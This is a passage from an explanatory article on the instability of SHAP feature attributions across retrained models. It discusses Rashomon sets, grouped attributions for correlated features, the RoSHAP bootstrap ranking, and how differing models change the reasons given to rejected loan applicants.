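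In a third example, random forests predicted income from census data. For one woman with a low prediction, every forest in the set gave gender a score close to zero. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use such a result in court. That would be risky because the data also record relationship status, with values such as "husband" and "wife", so a model can use gender without the gender column.

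The method can search the Rashomon set efficiently for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not for neural networks. With networks, researchers can only compare the instances they have trained, and five are too few to establish agreement. Even if 45% of all instances ranked two features in the opposite order, five instances would still all agree on the usual order 5% of the time. Training more instances can only remove statements from the report, because a statement is kept only if every instance agrees with it. If the gap between two features is twice its spread over seeds, there is an 89% chance that five instances will all agree on the order, but only a 10% chance that 100 will. Researchers therefore have to report how many instances they compared.

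### Totals for groups of correlated features

When only the split between correlated features is unstable, their total can be reliable. Adding the attributions for income and debt ratio within each instance gives 0.70, 0.68, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.67. The average is 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.71, which is less than a quarter as wide as the interval for income alone.

Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total attribution and its share of the overall total, and warning that the order within the group is unstable. For this applicant, a lender could write that income and debt ratio together account for 0.69 of a total of 0.96, or 72%, and that retraining the network changes which of the two is larger.

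The scores need to keep their signs when the lender adds them. In the dataset with two identical inputs, the weights (11, −9) predict as well as (1, 1). The signed total is 2 in both cases, but the total of absolute values is 20 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Caraker and colleagues average absolute SHAP values, so their group totals can overstate the importance of features that cancel out.

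Totals also favour large groups, since six minor features can add up to more than a single major feature. Correlation alone doesn't justify merging features. In a set of real loans, the applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much, and Z was above 36. Merging the two would have discarded a reliable ranking.

### RoSHAP: a ranking that penalises instability

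Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, keep a complete ranking but give unstable features a lower score. They use the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing examples from the existing data with replacement:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training data. It contains about 63% of the original examples, some of them several times.
2. Train a model on the sample.
3. Compute SHAP values for the examples left out of the sample, and add up each feature's absolute values.
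4. Repeat this many times to get a distribution of totals for each feature.
5. Rank the features by (1 − P₀) × m²/s.

P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals, and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. The formula multiplies how often a feature is active (1 − P₀), how strong it is (m) and how stable it is (m/s). A feature that is always active, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, has a RoSHAP score of 50. A feature whose total is 10 in half the runs and zero in the rest has a standard deviation of 5, so its RoSHAP score is 10.

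Xiang and colleagues argue that a few runs are enough to estimate the distribution when the totals are roughly normal. They simulated 600 cases with 1,000 features, 10 of which mattered, and trained boosted trees. With 1,000 runs, RoSHAP ranked eight of the 10 in the top 12, and the lowest-ranked of the 10 was 85th. With 10 runs, it also ranked eight in the top 12, but the lowest fell to 317th. SHAP values from a single model placed only five in the top 12 and gave the strongest feature a score of zero.

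The truly important features in the real datasets are unknown, so Xiang and colleagues retrained models on the highest-ranked features and measured how accurately they predicted. On leukaemia data with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, models trained on RoSHAP's selections had strong accuracy. On data about molecules and indoor positioning, they did about as well as models trained on other methods' selections. The researchers also fine-tuned a vision transformer 50 times on CIFAR-10. For one photograph of a ship, the highest-scored patch was on the water in one run and on the ship in another, while the combined map mainly highlighted the ship.

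These tests do not show whether the RoSHAP formula adds anything to plain averaging, because they do not compare it with average SHAP values from the same bootstrap runs. The formula can also penalise correlated features too heavily. It gives savings 1.13 and debt ratio 1.11 when applied to the five scores in the table, so savings ranks higher even though debt ratio has the larger score in every instance. Debt ratio ranks lower because credit shifts between it and income from seed to seed.

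### Why the bootstrap does not replace new seeds

The bootstrap shows how an explanation might change with a different sample of data. Xiang and colleagues used a fixed seed for their models of tabular data and left randomness in the model to future work. In the dataset with two identical inputs, every bootstrap sample contains both copies. With instance A's seed, every run therefore ends at the weights (1.5, 0.5), and x₁ gets three times the RoSHAP score of x₂. With instance B's seed, the scores are reversed.

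Caraker and colleagues found that, for boosted trees on the breast cancer data, changing only the training algorithm's internal randomness made 67 of the 435 pairs unstable, while changing only the training examples made 45 unstable. Drawing a new seed for every bootstrap sample would cover both sources of variation, but measuring how much each contributes requires several seeds per sample.

### One applicant and 25 models

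In the United States, lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. For the lending test mentioned earlier, Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with eight features. Five were kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, with a correlation of 0.7, and the other three were uncorrelated. They trained 25 boosted tree models and compared the models' highest-ranked reasons for each of 6,602 rejected applicants. For 43.2% of them, the reason depended on which model the lender used. The most common switch was between salary and bonus. The top two reasons changed for 71.8%.

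The 43.2% is the share of rejected applicants for whom the 25 models did not all give the same reason, not the chance that two models give an applicant different reasons. An applicant counts even if only one model differs from the other 24, in which case two randomly chosen models disagree 8% of the time. If every affected applicant were like this, two models would disagree for only 3.5% of all rejected applicants. The true figure could be much higher, but the published percentages do not show how the models split.

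With a group total, the reason would be "income" whenever the models disagree only about which kind of income matters most. An applicant may still need to know which kind the deployed model used, so the lender can give that model's main reason and say how many retrained instances share it. If the lender had deployed instance 1 from the table, it would name income as the main reason in the notice and add that two of four other instances ranked debt ratio first.
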